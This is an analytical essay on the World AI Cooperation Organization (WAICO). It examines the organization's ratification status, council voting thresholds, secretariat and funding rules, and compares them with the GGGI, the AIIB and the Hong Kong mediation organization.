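The WAICO agreement doesn't forbid members from also belonging to the American coalition. But Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries that also join the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the coalition. The draft is a political demand with no procedure for expelling anyone, so Kazakhstan has broken no rule. Sytnik expects Kazakhstan to be the first country to find out whether a government can still work with both sides. The same warning could apply to Singapore, a member of Pax Silica that is deciding whether to join WAICO.

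If Washington acts on the draft, the American group will demand more exclusive loyalty than the Chinese one does. That would help Beijing's argument that it is the side offering open cooperation. It might also keep some of the governments best placed to resist Beijing from joining WAICO, since countries with good alternatives can object more freely.

WAICO deals with regulation and training, while Pax Silica deals with hardware, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026). The service notes that the United States also has a joint statement on AI opportunities, which 35 countries supported in June. The number is close to WAICO's, though a country can endorse a statement without taking on treaty obligations.

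The Ukrainian service believes that Beijing wants to turn access to Chinese AI into lasting influence, and that member states could adopt China's approach to regulation without direct political pressure. It also expects membership to deepen Russia's dependence on Chinese technology. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in portraying Moscow as the junior partner, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. A ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and builds its services on Chinese models has practical reasons to prefer rules that fit them. A ministry that relied on American models would have similar reasons to prefer rules that fit those, and neither ministry would need to belong to WAICO.

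### Is the treaty in force?

Signing a treaty usually signals an intention to join, but a state is bound only when it ratifies or formally accepts the text. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify it, Yicai reported. He also spoke of moving preparations for the organization forward and getting it running.

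Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree later that month and told its Foreign Ministry to notify China, Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. China is notified because its government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has ratified it.

The Russian business site Klerk (2026) says that the agreement "enters into force" on 26 November 2026, and gives the same date for when the Russian decree took effect. Russian government decrees often take effect once seven full days have passed after the day of publication, so a decree published on 18 November would apply from the 26th. The site probably applied the decree's date to the whole treaty.

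The treaty could already be in force, since some founding agreements need only a handful of ratifications and other signatories may have followed China and Russia. But those two are only a small share of the 38 founders, and Sytnik noted in September that many had not finished the process. Until the required number have ratified, the council does not legally exist, and those doing the preparatory work, so far mostly the Chinese government, remain in charge of it.

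### The November meeting in Beijing

Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls a meeting held in Beijing that November the organization's "first summit". The two Iranian delegates it quotes were officials from the Foreign Ministry and from the office of the vice-president for science, so the meeting was probably not a summit of national leaders. The article doesn't report any decisions. It is also unreliable on procedure, because it says in one place that Iran agreed to join in August and in another that Iran signed with the first group on 16 July. Fudan University dates Iran's signature to 31 July.

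The meeting was most likely another preparatory session for signatories, like the one in Shanghai in July. It could have been a formal council session only if the treaty was in force by then. It is unclear whether the meeting adopted anything.

Still, the Iranian proposals are an early example of members trying to put items on the agenda. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, from the vice-president's office, proposed a department for AI ethics within WAICO and said that some member states had received the idea well. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, from the Foreign Ministry, called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticized "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. Both fit with what China already says about the technology gap.

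Ghaebi also asked for action against the military use of AI. He accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against Iran and blamed it for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab. This request is harder for WAICO to take up because, as Sytnik explains, the founding agreement restricts the organization to civilian uses. That restriction was drafted before the members first met, and it probably puts a department or programme on military AI beyond the organization's powers.

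The restriction suits many members, who may not want to discuss their military software in Shanghai, and China has the most advanced military of any member. It may also have made signing easier for governments with close military ties to Washington. The topic may be off the agenda because nearly all members prefer that, even if one does not.

### Basu's prediction since July

Basu predicted that China would build a consensus in WAICO and then take it to the UN. He based this partly on a precedent from 2024, when the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. The group behind the resolution, which China and Zambia co-chair, has about eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies. Basu also expected WAICO to connect the AI cooperation centres that China has set up with BRICS and Laos.

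The first half of the prediction matches what Chinese officials say they want. Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO was meant to "build international consensus" and to promote practical cooperation and training. The July 17 meeting gave Beijing a chance to put proposals to all the signatories at once. But neither that meeting nor the Iranian account of the November one shows the members agreeing on a common position. Meetings and stated intentions are weak evidence for the prediction, since any new organization would have both.

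Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing, but within three months 38 governments, nearly all from the developing world, had signed up to one. He may still be right in his broader argument that developing countries want to deal with several powers at once and that most would not adopt China's state-centred view of AI wholesale. Kazakhstan fits that description well, and Bangladesh and Singapore are even more cautious.

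There is less evidence about the second half. A reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 17 July how WAICO would relate to the UN's platforms on AI. Spokesman Lin Jian replied that China had always wanted AI governance to proceed within the UN framework, and cited the General Assembly resolution, Xinhua reported. He did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work or whether WAICO's members would act together in New York. WAICO was then only a day old, and even a few months without a joint UN initiative would be weak evidence against Basu.

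BRICS provided the best early test of whether support for WAICO carries over into other forums. Sytnik points out that its Delhi Declaration of 12 September welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO, although seven of the eleven members had signed the agreement. BRICS works by consensus, so any of the four that had stayed out could have objected. As host and chair of the negotiations, India may also have kept WAICO out. If so, China lost to the same kind of agenda power that critics fear it will use in Shanghai. It may also be that no member pushed to include WAICO.

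The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, so a single government could not block one proposed by WAICO's members. But those 38 states make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and the group that China already chairs with Zambia is more than twice as large. As a voting bloc, WAICO therefore adds little to what Beijing has. Its advantage would be a permanent staff that could draft common positions between UN sessions. How much China controls that staff depends on the founding agreement.

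## Votes, staff and money in the founding agreement

Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the text of the agreement, and two commentators describe its articles in some detail. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the main articles on a law blog in August 2026. Sytnik wrote about the agreement for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in September. Their accounts cover somewhat different points, and neither covers everything.

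The agreement gives China very few explicit advantages. The headquarters is in Shanghai and the Chinese government is the depositary, but nothing in WAICO's voting rules favours China, which has one council vote like every other member. That is less voting power than it has at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), an earlier Chinese-founded body with weighted votes. The doubts are mostly about matters that the members still have to settle.

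### The council and its chair

Article 5 creates a council and a secretariat. Every member state sits on the council, which makes the decisions and elects a chair at its annual plenary session. Under Article 6, it must elect the chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Sytnik reports a similar requirement for the secretariat's staff, but no compulsory rotation between regions for either the chair or the staff.

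"Due regard" is a weak obligation. Members would find it awkward to elect a Chinese chair three years running, but no rule would stop them. Magliveras adds that the agreement does not set out what the chair may do, and he expects the rules of procedure to fill the gap. The chair's procedural powers, which mattered so much in Tallberg's EU cases, will therefore depend on rules that the first members adopt. If the chair changes every year, the secretariat will soon know the files better than any chair.

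Sytnik's main complaint about the structure is that WAICO has no permanent, independent source of scientific advice, although it intends to help align rules and technical standards. But the council can create subsidiary bodies, as Magliveras notes, so members could add a scientific panel without reopening the treaty. They could create the ethics department that Iran proposed in November in the same way.

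Until then, small delegations would rely largely on the secretariat's papers, though they could also consult the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose terms of reference the General Assembly adopted in 2025.

### A wide remit

Article 3 lets WAICO match supply with demand among its members, help them build AI capacity, and support joint research and open-source work. It can also align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, "build policy consensus", and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a short summary for post-Soviet communications officials, lists harmonizing technical standards first among the main functions. Magliveras's fuller list has matching supply with demand first and standards third.

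The remit in Article 3 is so wide that whoever sets the work programme will have a lot of choice. A secretariat could spend its first five years on training courses, or on a common standard for AI agents, and stay within it. China has already indicated a preference, which most members probably share. Yicai reported on 9 November that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the developing world.

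Magliveras thinks more than training could be at stake. He argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and says WAICO could adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its own discussions. This argument offers a legal route by which Basu's prediction about the UN could come true.

But the mechanism works only if the council can bind its members, and neither commentator identifies an article that clearly gives it that power. The verbs in Article 3 are "align", "coordinate" and "share". A council decision on a common standard may be only advice, which an outvoted government could ignore. Even then, a ministry elsewhere could copy the standard into a tender for a hospital system.

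### Three ratifications

Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China ratified first, in a one-sentence decision of its legislature that Xinhua published without any reservation. Russia accepted the text later in November, so one more founder would be enough to bring it into force.

As depositary of the agreement, the Chinese government keeps the count of states that have joined. International law requires it to do this impartially, but other governments have to rely on it to learn whether WAICO legally exists.

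Magliveras worries about the low number. Under Article 7, two-thirds of the member states make a quorum, and a motion without consensus needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". With three members, two would be a quorum, and he writes that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. That is true only if the other member abstains, because one vote out of two is not two-thirds. He also says 13 votes would be enough with the 29 original signatories, but it would take 14, because the quorum would be 20 and 13 is just under two-thirds of that.

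His worry still holds after these corrections. If ten founders had ratified, seven could hold a session and five could carry a motion. Nothing suggests that China plans to convene such a small council, which would look odd after Beijing's announcements about 38 founders. But the council's first decisions will include the financial regulations, and presumably the rules of procedure and the first head of staff. Governments that can accept a treaty by decree, as Russia's did, may vote on these before governments that need their parliament's approval can join. Governments that joined later would need two-thirds of the votes to change the decisions.

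### Twenty newcomers

The council must try for consensus first. The two-thirds vote applies only when members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted". It is unclear who decides when that has happened, though it is probably the chair. The possibility of a vote also affects the talks beforehand, because a delegation that knows it would lose will usually accept a small concession instead. An objection therefore counts for much more when enough members share it to win a vote.

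A two-thirds majority requires at least two votes in favour for every vote against. If all the founders have ratified and vote together, every newcomer votes against them, and nobody abstains or stays away, the newcomers can block a motion only if there is more than one of them for every two founders.

If all 38 founders voted together, it would take 20 newcomers to block them, because 38 of 57 votes is exactly two-thirds and 38 of 58 is about 65.5 per cent. The 27 EU states, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan would make 31, more than enough. The G7 countries alone could block united founders only while no more than 13 founders had ratified.

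This calculation gives the same answer whether the threshold is two-thirds of all members or two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as everybody votes. If the threshold counted all members, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. Under a "present and voting" rule, organizations normally leave abstentions out of the count. Assuming WAICO does too, the results would be as follows.

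| Founders in favour | Newcomers against | Newcomers abstaining or absent | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 19 | 0 | 66.7% | Passes |
| 38 | 20 | 0 | 65.5% | Fails |
| 38 | 19 | 1 | 66.7% | Passes |
| 38 | 31 | 0 | 55.1% | Fails |
| 38 | 19 | 12 | 66.7% | Passes |

So China could pass a motion if only 12 of a Western group of 31 abstained, or if eight voted in favour. EU governments often disagree about China, and many would find it hard to oppose a motion on, say, training for African hospitals.

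The founders might not vote together either. If five of them sided with the newcomers, 12 newcomers would be enough to block a motion. Thirteen founders could block one without any newcomers, since the remaining 25 of 38 votes is less than two-thirds. A government that wants to restrain the host could find it much easier to persuade Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and ten other founders to vote no than to bring in 20 new members.

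Members can also block decisions by denying the council a quorum. With 38 founders and 12 newcomers, for example, 34 of the 50 members would have to attend. If five founders missed the session and all the newcomers walked out, only 33 members would remain and the council could not decide anything. If the newcomers stayed and voted no, they would lose 33 to 12. But a walkout would also block anything the newcomers wanted from the session, and it is easy to defeat because most founders could send a diplomat from their embassy in Beijing.

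### Admission and exit

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. Tehran Times describes the agreement as stressing open participation, without conditions tied to political systems or values. But the council approves each application, and if the usual voting rule applies to admissions, 13 of the 38 founders could block an applicant. Founders who wanted to keep control could admit 19 Western states but refuse any more.

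Beijing would probably not want to be seen refusing applicants, since that would undo much of the benefit of its open invitation. The more realistic obstacle is that 20 Western governments would have to want to join at about the same time. Magliveras doubts that the EU will ever be interested, because it already has binding AI legislation. The EU may therefore not need WAICO's rules, but it still has reason to care about rules that 38 other countries might adopt.

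Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes whatever it owed before, including unpaid dues. A government that decided to leave after losing an important vote would therefore remain a member, and keep paying, for at least another year.

Sytnik reports that members have to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A member that thought the secretariat had exceeded its powers could complain, seek votes or leave, but could not take the matter to court. Neither Sytnik nor Magliveras describes a procedure for amending the agreement. If it has none, general treaty law applies, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. That would protect a minority from unwelcome changes but make gaps in the treaty hard to fix.

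### What a blocking group could not reach

Twenty votes are enough to block a decision but not to pass one. To amend a draft against the founders' wishes, the group of 31 would need 46 of the 69 votes, so it would have to win over 15 founders. If it failed, it could only accept the drafter's text or block it. Having no text is sometimes a good result for the group, but a member that needs the training fund would disagree and would blame those who blocked the text.

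Most of the secretariat's work also never comes to a vote. Suppose a member asks WAICO to help it find a language model for its tax office. Someone in Shanghai writes the specification, decides which suppliers to list and chooses the tests they have to pass. A specification that follows Chinese standards would favour Chinese suppliers, even if its author used those standards only because they were familiar. A council that meets in plenary once a year cannot check hundreds of these choices. It could order a review, but members friendly to China might vote against one.

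The blocking group also has little power over voluntary projects. It could refuse a donation to WAICO, because outside money needs the council's approval, but the donor could still spend the money on the same project outside WAICO. China could provide the training places and the weather-warning system that Xi has promised without asking the council. At most, the blocking group could keep WAICO's name off such a project, which has some value if a member objects to the project's terms.

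### The head of the secretariat

The most important gap in the published commentary concerns the head of the secretariat. Neither Sytnik nor Magliveras explains who nominates this person, how long they serve or whether the council can dismiss them. They also do not say who proposes the council's agenda and the budget. In most international organizations the secretariat drafts both and the members approve them, and WAICO will probably do the same.

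No appointment was public by the November meeting in Beijing. The Tehran Times report of that meeting mentions no head or staff, so Chinese ministries were probably still doing the secretariat's work. In August, Magliveras had described WAICO as "a project devised and so far executed by one state".

If the council chooses the head by its usual rule, a third of the members plus one could block a candidate. This gives the other founders real influence over the first appointment if they use it early. Blocking works less well afterwards, because a deadlock over a successor would probably leave the existing head or a deputy in charge. The regional balance requirement would help bring in staff from many countries, but it would not determine who supervises the drafting.

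China's Foreign Ministry called WAICO an "independent" intergovernmental organization in its account of the signing ceremony. Such organizations usually support that description with a rule, like the one in the UN Charter, that staff may not take instructions from any government. Neither commentator mentions such a rule in the WAICO agreement, though it is so common that a lawyer might not bother to report it. If the agreement lacks one, the council could still add it to the staff regulations.

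### Dues and donations

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union sorts its members into ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's council can also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds this choice of model puzzling. It may have saved time, because almost every country already has a postal class and nobody had to negotiate a new scale.

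A borrowed scale has some advantages for a wary member. It gives the host less room to reward friends with low dues, although the council's discretion still leaves some. The top class also caps the biggest economies' dues. If China wants to pay much more than the other large members, it will probably have to do so outside the regular dues.

The agreement lets WAICO accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and others if the council approves them and they do not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter the organization's purposes or functions. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members, while Sytnik mentions voluntary funds from states without limiting them to non-members. On Magliveras's reading, the Chinese government could not use this clause to give more than its dues. Chinese companies could give money on either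 reading.

Sytnik lists three safeguards that the agreement lacks: a cap on any one donor's share, a compulsory public register of income, and a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. The existing conditions might not be enough without them, as an invented case shows. Dues bring in 10 million dollars a year, and a cloud computing company in Shanghai offers another 15 million to train officials on its own platform. Training is one of WAICO's functions, so the gift does not distort those functions. The council approves it by 30 votes to eight. The company now pays for 60 per cent of the organization's activities, and officials from 25 countries learn to build public services on its products.

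The donor here has decided which of WAICO's functions gets the money, though no one has broken a rule and the officials may be very glad of the training. The agreement does not favour Chinese donors, and an American company could do the same if the council let it. But Chinese donors are closer to the secretariat and have more reason to give.

WAICO can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services to members and perhaps to non-members. The Postal Union has a similar mix of income from dues, fees, voluntary contributions and payments for the services of its affiliated cooperatives. A secretariat that earns its own money depends less on the host and the donors, but also less on the members.

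### How Seoul wrote its agreement

Like WAICO, the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI) has a wealthy Asian host, South Korea, and a mission to help poorer countries, in its case to plan economic growth that does less damage to the environment. It began there in 2010 as a non-profit foundation and became a treaty organization two years later, with its headquarters in Seoul. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, also needed only three ratifications.

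The host's people did the early work in Seoul too. Under the agreement, the Korean foundation served as the secretariat until the new one existed, and the foundation's executive director ran the institute until the members appointed someone. But the agreement also addressed Magliveras's worry about a tiny first session. It let states that had signed but not yet ratified vote at the first session of the Assembly, where all members sit, and win seats on the smaller Council. A similar clause in Shanghai would have let all 38 founders adopt the first rules together.

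| | WAICO, Shanghai | GGGI, Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Host's seat | One seat among all members | Permanent seat on a Council of up to 17 |
| Depositary | Chinese government | The institute's Director-General |
| Joining | Council approves each applicant | Open to UN members that support its objectives |
| Head of staff | Not described by Magliveras or Sytnik | Council nominates, Assembly appoints for four years, with a further term possible |
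| Members' money | Annual dues | Voluntary contributions |
| Openness about money | No compulsory public register of income | Yearly independent audit; disclosure policy must cover the accounts |
| Amendment | Not described by Magliveras or Sytnik | Three-quarters of the parties must accept |
| Notice to leave | At least one year | Six months |

South Korea kept a permanent Council seat, a privilege that China did not take. The seat carries one vote out of at most 16, since the Director-General has no vote. Experts or non-state actors hold five of the other votes, so a scientist or a company executive can help decide the institute's work programme and budget, whereas only governments vote in Shanghai.

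Donors have far more formal power in Seoul. The agreement distinguishes contributing members, which provide at least 15 million dollars in core funding over three years or 10 million over the first two, from participating members, which provide less. Without consensus, a decision needs a majority of all members voting and a majority within each group. If the institute had 40 members, eight of them contributing, four contributing members could block any ordinary decision, whereas in a WAICO of 40 members, 14 would have to vote no. Half of the participating members could also block a decision, which gives the institute's poorer members the same protection.

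A Western government that can afford the contribution would therefore find it easier to restrain the host in Seoul than at WAICO. WAICO's rule is more equal, and a country like Lesotho might well prefer it. If WAICO copied the Seoul rule, China would be one of a few contributing members, so the change could strengthen China as easily as its critics.

Of the Seoul agreement's provisions, the rules on staff would help most in Shanghai. The Director-General prepares the operational and financial documents, so the secretariat writes the first draft there too. But the members choose the Director-General by a known procedure, and the Director-General and staff may neither "seek nor receive instructions from any state". The agreement also requires a disclosure policy for the discussions and documents of the Council and the Assembly. Outsiders could use those papers to see which items the secretariat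 had postponed or dropped, which is the hardest thing to find out about any agenda.

These written rules do not show how South Korea behaved as host, but WAICO's members could adopt most of them without amending their treaty. The council writes the financial regulations, which could include an audit, a public register and a cap on donors. It could probably also adopt staff rules and a disclosure policy. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, 26 could pass all of these measures, even without China's vote.

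## Two earlier treaty bodies founded by China

WAICO has barely begun work, but China has founded two earlier treaty organizations, both based in China. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing in January 2016 with most of Western Europe among its members. The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), which helps states and companies settle disputes, opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 with no Western members.

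### Why Western governments joined the bank

Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013, and a year later 22 Asian countries signed a memorandum to set it up. Washington urged its allies to stay out. *China's answer to World Bank faces its next test* (2026), an opinion column in the Oman Observer, describes American warnings that the bank would be a diplomatic tool of Beijing and fall short of the World Bank's standards.

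Britain went against American wishes on 12 March 2015 by applying to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Germany, France and Italy followed within a week. An unnamed American official complained to the press of London's "constant accommodation" of China. The British government said it wanted British companies to share in Asian growth and thought that a founding member could hold the bank to good standards of governance from the inside. The timing also mattered, because China had set the end of March as the deadline for applying to be a founder. Once Britain had applied, the others could see that the bank would have Western members even if they stayed out.

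American reluctance to join the AIIB had precedents. Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*, writes that Washington was at first reluctant to support the regional development banks for Latin America and Asia, partly because it did not want competitors for the World Bank. Both times it changed its mind for foreign policy reasons and became a leading shareholder. It stayed out of the AIIB, as did Japan. Lichtenstein was the AIIB's first general counsel, so she knows its design well but is hardly a neutral judge of it.

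### What the Europeans changed

The founders negotiated the bank's charter, the Articles of Agreement, at five meetings between November 2014 and May 2015. India, Kazakhstan and Singapore each co-chaired the meeting they hosted. The Europeans applied in March, so they attended at most the last two or three meetings. The negotiators adopted the final text in Singapore on 22 May.

The bank's charter contains much of what the Europeans said they wanted. The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) require every project to comply with policies on environmental and social impacts. The bank may not restrict procurement to particular countries, must publish audited accounts and must have a policy on disclosing information. Staff "owe their duty entirely to the Bank and to no other authority".

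Older development banks had similar clauses, so it is hard to credit the Europeans with any one of these. Lichtenstein gives a different reason for the resemblance. A new bank has to borrow on the capital markets, and investors and rating agencies could assess it more easily if it looked like banks they already knew. Beijing therefore had its own motive for adopting familiar rules, even if no Europeans had taken part, and the bank did get a triple-A rating.

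The Europeans' effect on voting power is much easier to measure. Members from outside Asia and Oceania, whom the charter calls non-regional, hold nearly a quarter of the shares. If they had stayed out and the other members had bought the same number of shares, China would have held about 35 per cent of the votes instead of the 26 per cent it got.

### How the veto works

Each member has one vote for every 100,000-dollar share it holds. Another 12 per cent of all votes are divided equally among the members, and each founder gets an extra 600 votes. If all 57 founders took up the shares the charter set aside for them, the count was as follows.

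| | All members | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 981,514 | 297,804 |
| Founding Member votes | 34,200 | 600 |
| Equally divided votes | 138,506 | 2,430 |
| Total | 1,154,220 | 300,834 |

China had 26.06 per cent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*, and 30.34 per cent of the shares. The bank's charter reserves the biggest decisions for a "Super Majority", which requires two-thirds of the governors (each member appoints one) holding at least three-quarters of the total voting power. The other 56 founders together had 73.94 per cent of the votes, about one percentage point short, so they could not pass such a decision without China.

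New members have not diluted China's veto, and they can't. International Intrigue's *China’s development bank just got a tad bigger* put China at 26.6 per cent of the vote in 2023, when the bank was about to have 109 members. The charter caps the capital at one million shares. If all of them were taken up and the bank had 110 members, China would still hold about 25.5 per cent of the vote, and it would stay above 25 per cent however many more joined. Raising the cap takes a Super Majority, so China would have to agree, and the charter would still let each member buy new shares in proportion to its existing ones.

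A quarter of the votes is enough to block a decision but not to pass one, and other groups can block decisions too. International Intrigue therefore goes too far in concluding that "Beijing calls the shots".

| Group at launch | Share of votes | Enough to block a Super Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| China | 26.1% | Yes |
| All 20 non-regional founders | 26.7% | Yes |
| The 17 European countries among them | 22.1% | No |
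| Those 17 and South Korea | 25.6% | Yes |

The non-regional group includes Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, which often disagree with Europe. But the Europeans needed only one medium-sized Asian ally, such as South Korea, to match the blocking power that China has on its own.

The veto covers electing and removing the president, increasing the capital, changing the size of the board of directors and suspending a member. Members can admit a new country by a majority of governors holding a majority of the votes, so China cannot keep an applicant out alone. The board also needs three-quarters of the votes for "major operational and financial policies". That probably covers the environmental rules, adopted in 2016 after the Europeans had joined. Europeans who want stricter rules need China's consent. China could loosen them without any European votes if all the other members agreed, because China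 and the non-European members held nearly 78 per cent of the votes at launch. To stop that, the Europeans would need an ally such as South Korea.

Americans can hardly object to the principle of such a veto, since the United States has one at the World Bank. Lichtenstein notes that amending the Bank's charter takes 85 per cent of the votes and that the United States holds just over 15 per cent. Members raised the threshold from 80 per cent in 1989 as part of a deal that let the American share fall below 20 per cent without ending its veto.

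The AIIB's veto applies to more decisions, though. Lichtenstein lists several powers that the charter reserves for the governors, most of them new compared with older banks, and many of them require a Super Majority.

### The president and the absent board

The president of the AIIB chairs the board of directors and heads the staff who write its papers, and so has more control over the agenda than the voting table shows. The charter therefore gives one person two of the positions that Tallberg and Häge found useful for steering the EU Council. The president votes only to break a tie, but a chair with a good staff seldom needs a vote to steer a board.

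Both of the bank's presidents have been former Chinese vice finance ministers. Jin Liqun served for the first ten years, and the governors then elected Zou Jiayi, whose five-year term began on 16 January 2026, according to Caproasia's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* (2025). The charter calls for an "open, transparent and merit-based process" and requires only that the president come from Asia or Oceania, so an Indian or an Australian would be eligible, but China can block any candidate.

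Similarly, every president of the World Bank has been an American citizen, and every president of the Asian Development Bank has been Japanese.

The AIIB's twelve directors, nine regional and three non-regional, do not live in Beijing. They meet quarterly and can vote online. Lichtenstein defends the arrangement and points out that the European Investment Bank has worked this way since 1957. She also recounts that John Maynard Keynes wanted the World Bank to have part-time directors who kept their jobs at home, because he thought the staff would do most of the work. The Americans successfully argued for resident directors, who could make quick decisions and learn the business through discussion.

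Their argument applies well to the AIIB. Directors who fly in four times a year have to rely on staff papers more than resident directors would. Any three directors can call a meeting, so the three non-regional directors can force a discussion, but only if they know there is something to discuss. The bank's fact sheet lists the president's delegated power to approve projects as one of the bank's advantages (AIIB, 2026). Delegating that power required three-quarters of the board's votes, and revoking it would presumably require the same. If so, China could keep the arrangement even if every other member wanted to end it.

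### Bob Pickard and Canada

Canada joined the bank in 2018, too late to be a founder. Its Parliament had passed an act, published by Justice Canada, to approve the agreement and pay for the shares.

Bob Pickard, a Canadian public relations executive who ran the bank's global communications, resigned on 14 June 2023 and left China immediately. He said publicly that Communist Party members dominated the bank, that its culture was toxic and that membership did not serve Canada's interests. Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, announced the same day that the government would halt all its activity at the bank while officials reviewed the allegations, and she did not rule out any outcome.

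The bank called Pickard's claims baseless. The following month it published an internal review by its management, which found no evidence that the Party had undue influence over its decisions. In December 2023 Canada kept the freeze in place and widened its own review to cover the bank's investments, governance and working culture. Canada did not announce a conclusion about Pickard's claims at that point.

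Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Pickard worked at headquarters and saw things that a visiting director would not, but he left on bad terms and described a general atmosphere more than particular decisions. The management was reviewing itself, and searching its files for orders from the Party might not reveal people who deferred to the Party out of habit or ambition.

Much also depends on what counts as control. Senior Chinese officials are nearly always Party members, so a bank that recruits former vice ministers will have Party members at the top. The Europeans must have known this when they joined. It would be far more serious if a Party group inside the bank were deciding on loans or appointments before the president took them to the board. Such a group would breach the charter, which forbids members to try to influence the staff.

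While Canada's participation is frozen, its unused votes, about 1 per cent of the total, make Super Majority decisions slightly harder to pass, because the threshold is based on all votes, whether or not they are cast. Ordinary decisions count only the votes cast, so Canada's absence slightly helps whichever side is winning. Withdrawal would take at least six months, after which the bank would buy back Canada's shares. Canada would remain liable for loans made while it was a member for as long as they were outstanding.

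### Testing whether loans follow politics

Few people outside a bank see how it chooses its president, but they can see whom it lends to, and researchers have used this to study American influence. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* cites several studies suggesting that allies of the United States tend to get better programmes from international lenders than other countries. This kind of influence works without a vote, through staff who know what the largest shareholder would like.

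Researchers could apply the same test to the AIIB by checking whether governments that side with China at the UN get more or cheaper loans than other governments of similar wealth and needs. They would have to allow for self-selection, since countries that expected to get along with Beijing joined sooner. A clear negative result would count against Pickard's account, though a positive one would not prove that Beijing gives orders.

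India, China's main rival in Asia, has borrowed more from the bank than any other country, which gives critics little support. But this is also poor evidence of the bank's independence, because India has more people and needs more infrastructure than the other borrowers, and is the second-largest shareholder.

Outside partners check some of the projects. AIIB (2026) reports one that it co-finances with the International Finance Corporation, a World Bank Group member with its own environmental and financial standards. Because AIIB needs partners and cheap credit, it has good reasons to avoid obviously political loans, regardless of its president's views.

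Oman Observer goes further, saying that the American prediction of 2015 has proved inaccurate. That is fair on standards, at least for the published rules. As for the bank being a diplomatic tool, Beijing has certainly gained prestige from a lender with 110 members, but a well-run bank could have brought that prestige as easily as a biased one, and perhaps more easily.

### How the mediation convention was written

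IOMed resembles WAICO more closely, because it is newer, has no capital and gives each member one vote. It is also better documented. Ji Xiaoxue, a senior legal officer in the office that prepared it, described the negotiations in a Chinese law journal (Ji 2025). Her account naturally presents that office in a good light, but it is detailed enough to show who did what.

In 2022, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and more than a dozen other states agreed on a joint statement to found the organization. The statement put China in charge of a preparatory office in Hong Kong. Only states that had signed or endorsed the statement could take part in the talks. It was not binding, so a sceptical government could have endorsed it and then argued for changes. But a government that doubted whether the organization should exist at all could not take part.

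The office served as both the secretariat and the chair's staff. It drafted the rules of procedure, the agendas, the meeting reports and the first full text of the convention. Its director, Sun Jin, chaired all five negotiating sessions with the consent of the other states. He had worked for China's Foreign Ministry since 1996, according to IOMed's *About Us*. The rules required the chair to be impartial and to represent no country, and Ji calls the office a neutral coordinator without political control. Sun may well have tried to be fair, but his office set the timetable, wrote the draft and proposed the compromises, which are nearly all the powers of a chair that Tallberg described.

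Between 17 and 19 states attended each session, all from Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. The office sent out its first draft nine weeks before the second session and gave a source for each clause. Every decision needed consensus, so any delegation could hold up the text, and delegations did change it.

| What the office or usual practice offered | What some states objected to | What the convention has |
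|---|---|---|
| No limit on the kinds of dispute between a state and a foreign person or company | Politically sensitive or criminal cases could come in | Commercial and investment disputes only |
| A detailed chapter on procedure | Too many technical arguments | A short chapter, with the rest left to later rules |
| A mediator may declare that a case cannot be settled | This could do political damage when both parties are states | No such power in the convention |
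| No separate chapter on training | Developing countries wanted one | A chapter, a committee and a fund |

Members also kept control of amendments, because several states did not want to leave these to the organization's council. If consensus fails, the parties can amend the convention by a two-thirds majority. The negotiators considered giving founders extra votes but rejected the idea, partly because it might discourage later members. Instead, each founder may name up to ten more mediators to one of the organization's two lists.

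China therefore did not dictate the text, and governments much weaker than Germany or France got clauses changed. They had less success with procedure. Some African delegations found it hard to work in English and asked to add French. The office objected that adding only one language would be unfair and that it could not afford several, so English remained the only working language. The delegations also chose a headquarters quickly. The office wrote the selection criteria, which included the financial support a host would offer. China presented its plans for Hong Kong in early 2024, and everyone agreed.

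These states had all accepted the basic idea before they arrived. Their changes mostly protected governments from unwelcome cases. China also wanted that protection, and has excluded its own disputes at the World Trade Organization from IOMed's services. Members could amend a Chinese draft, but the record doesn't show what would have happened if a large group had opposed something Beijing cared about.

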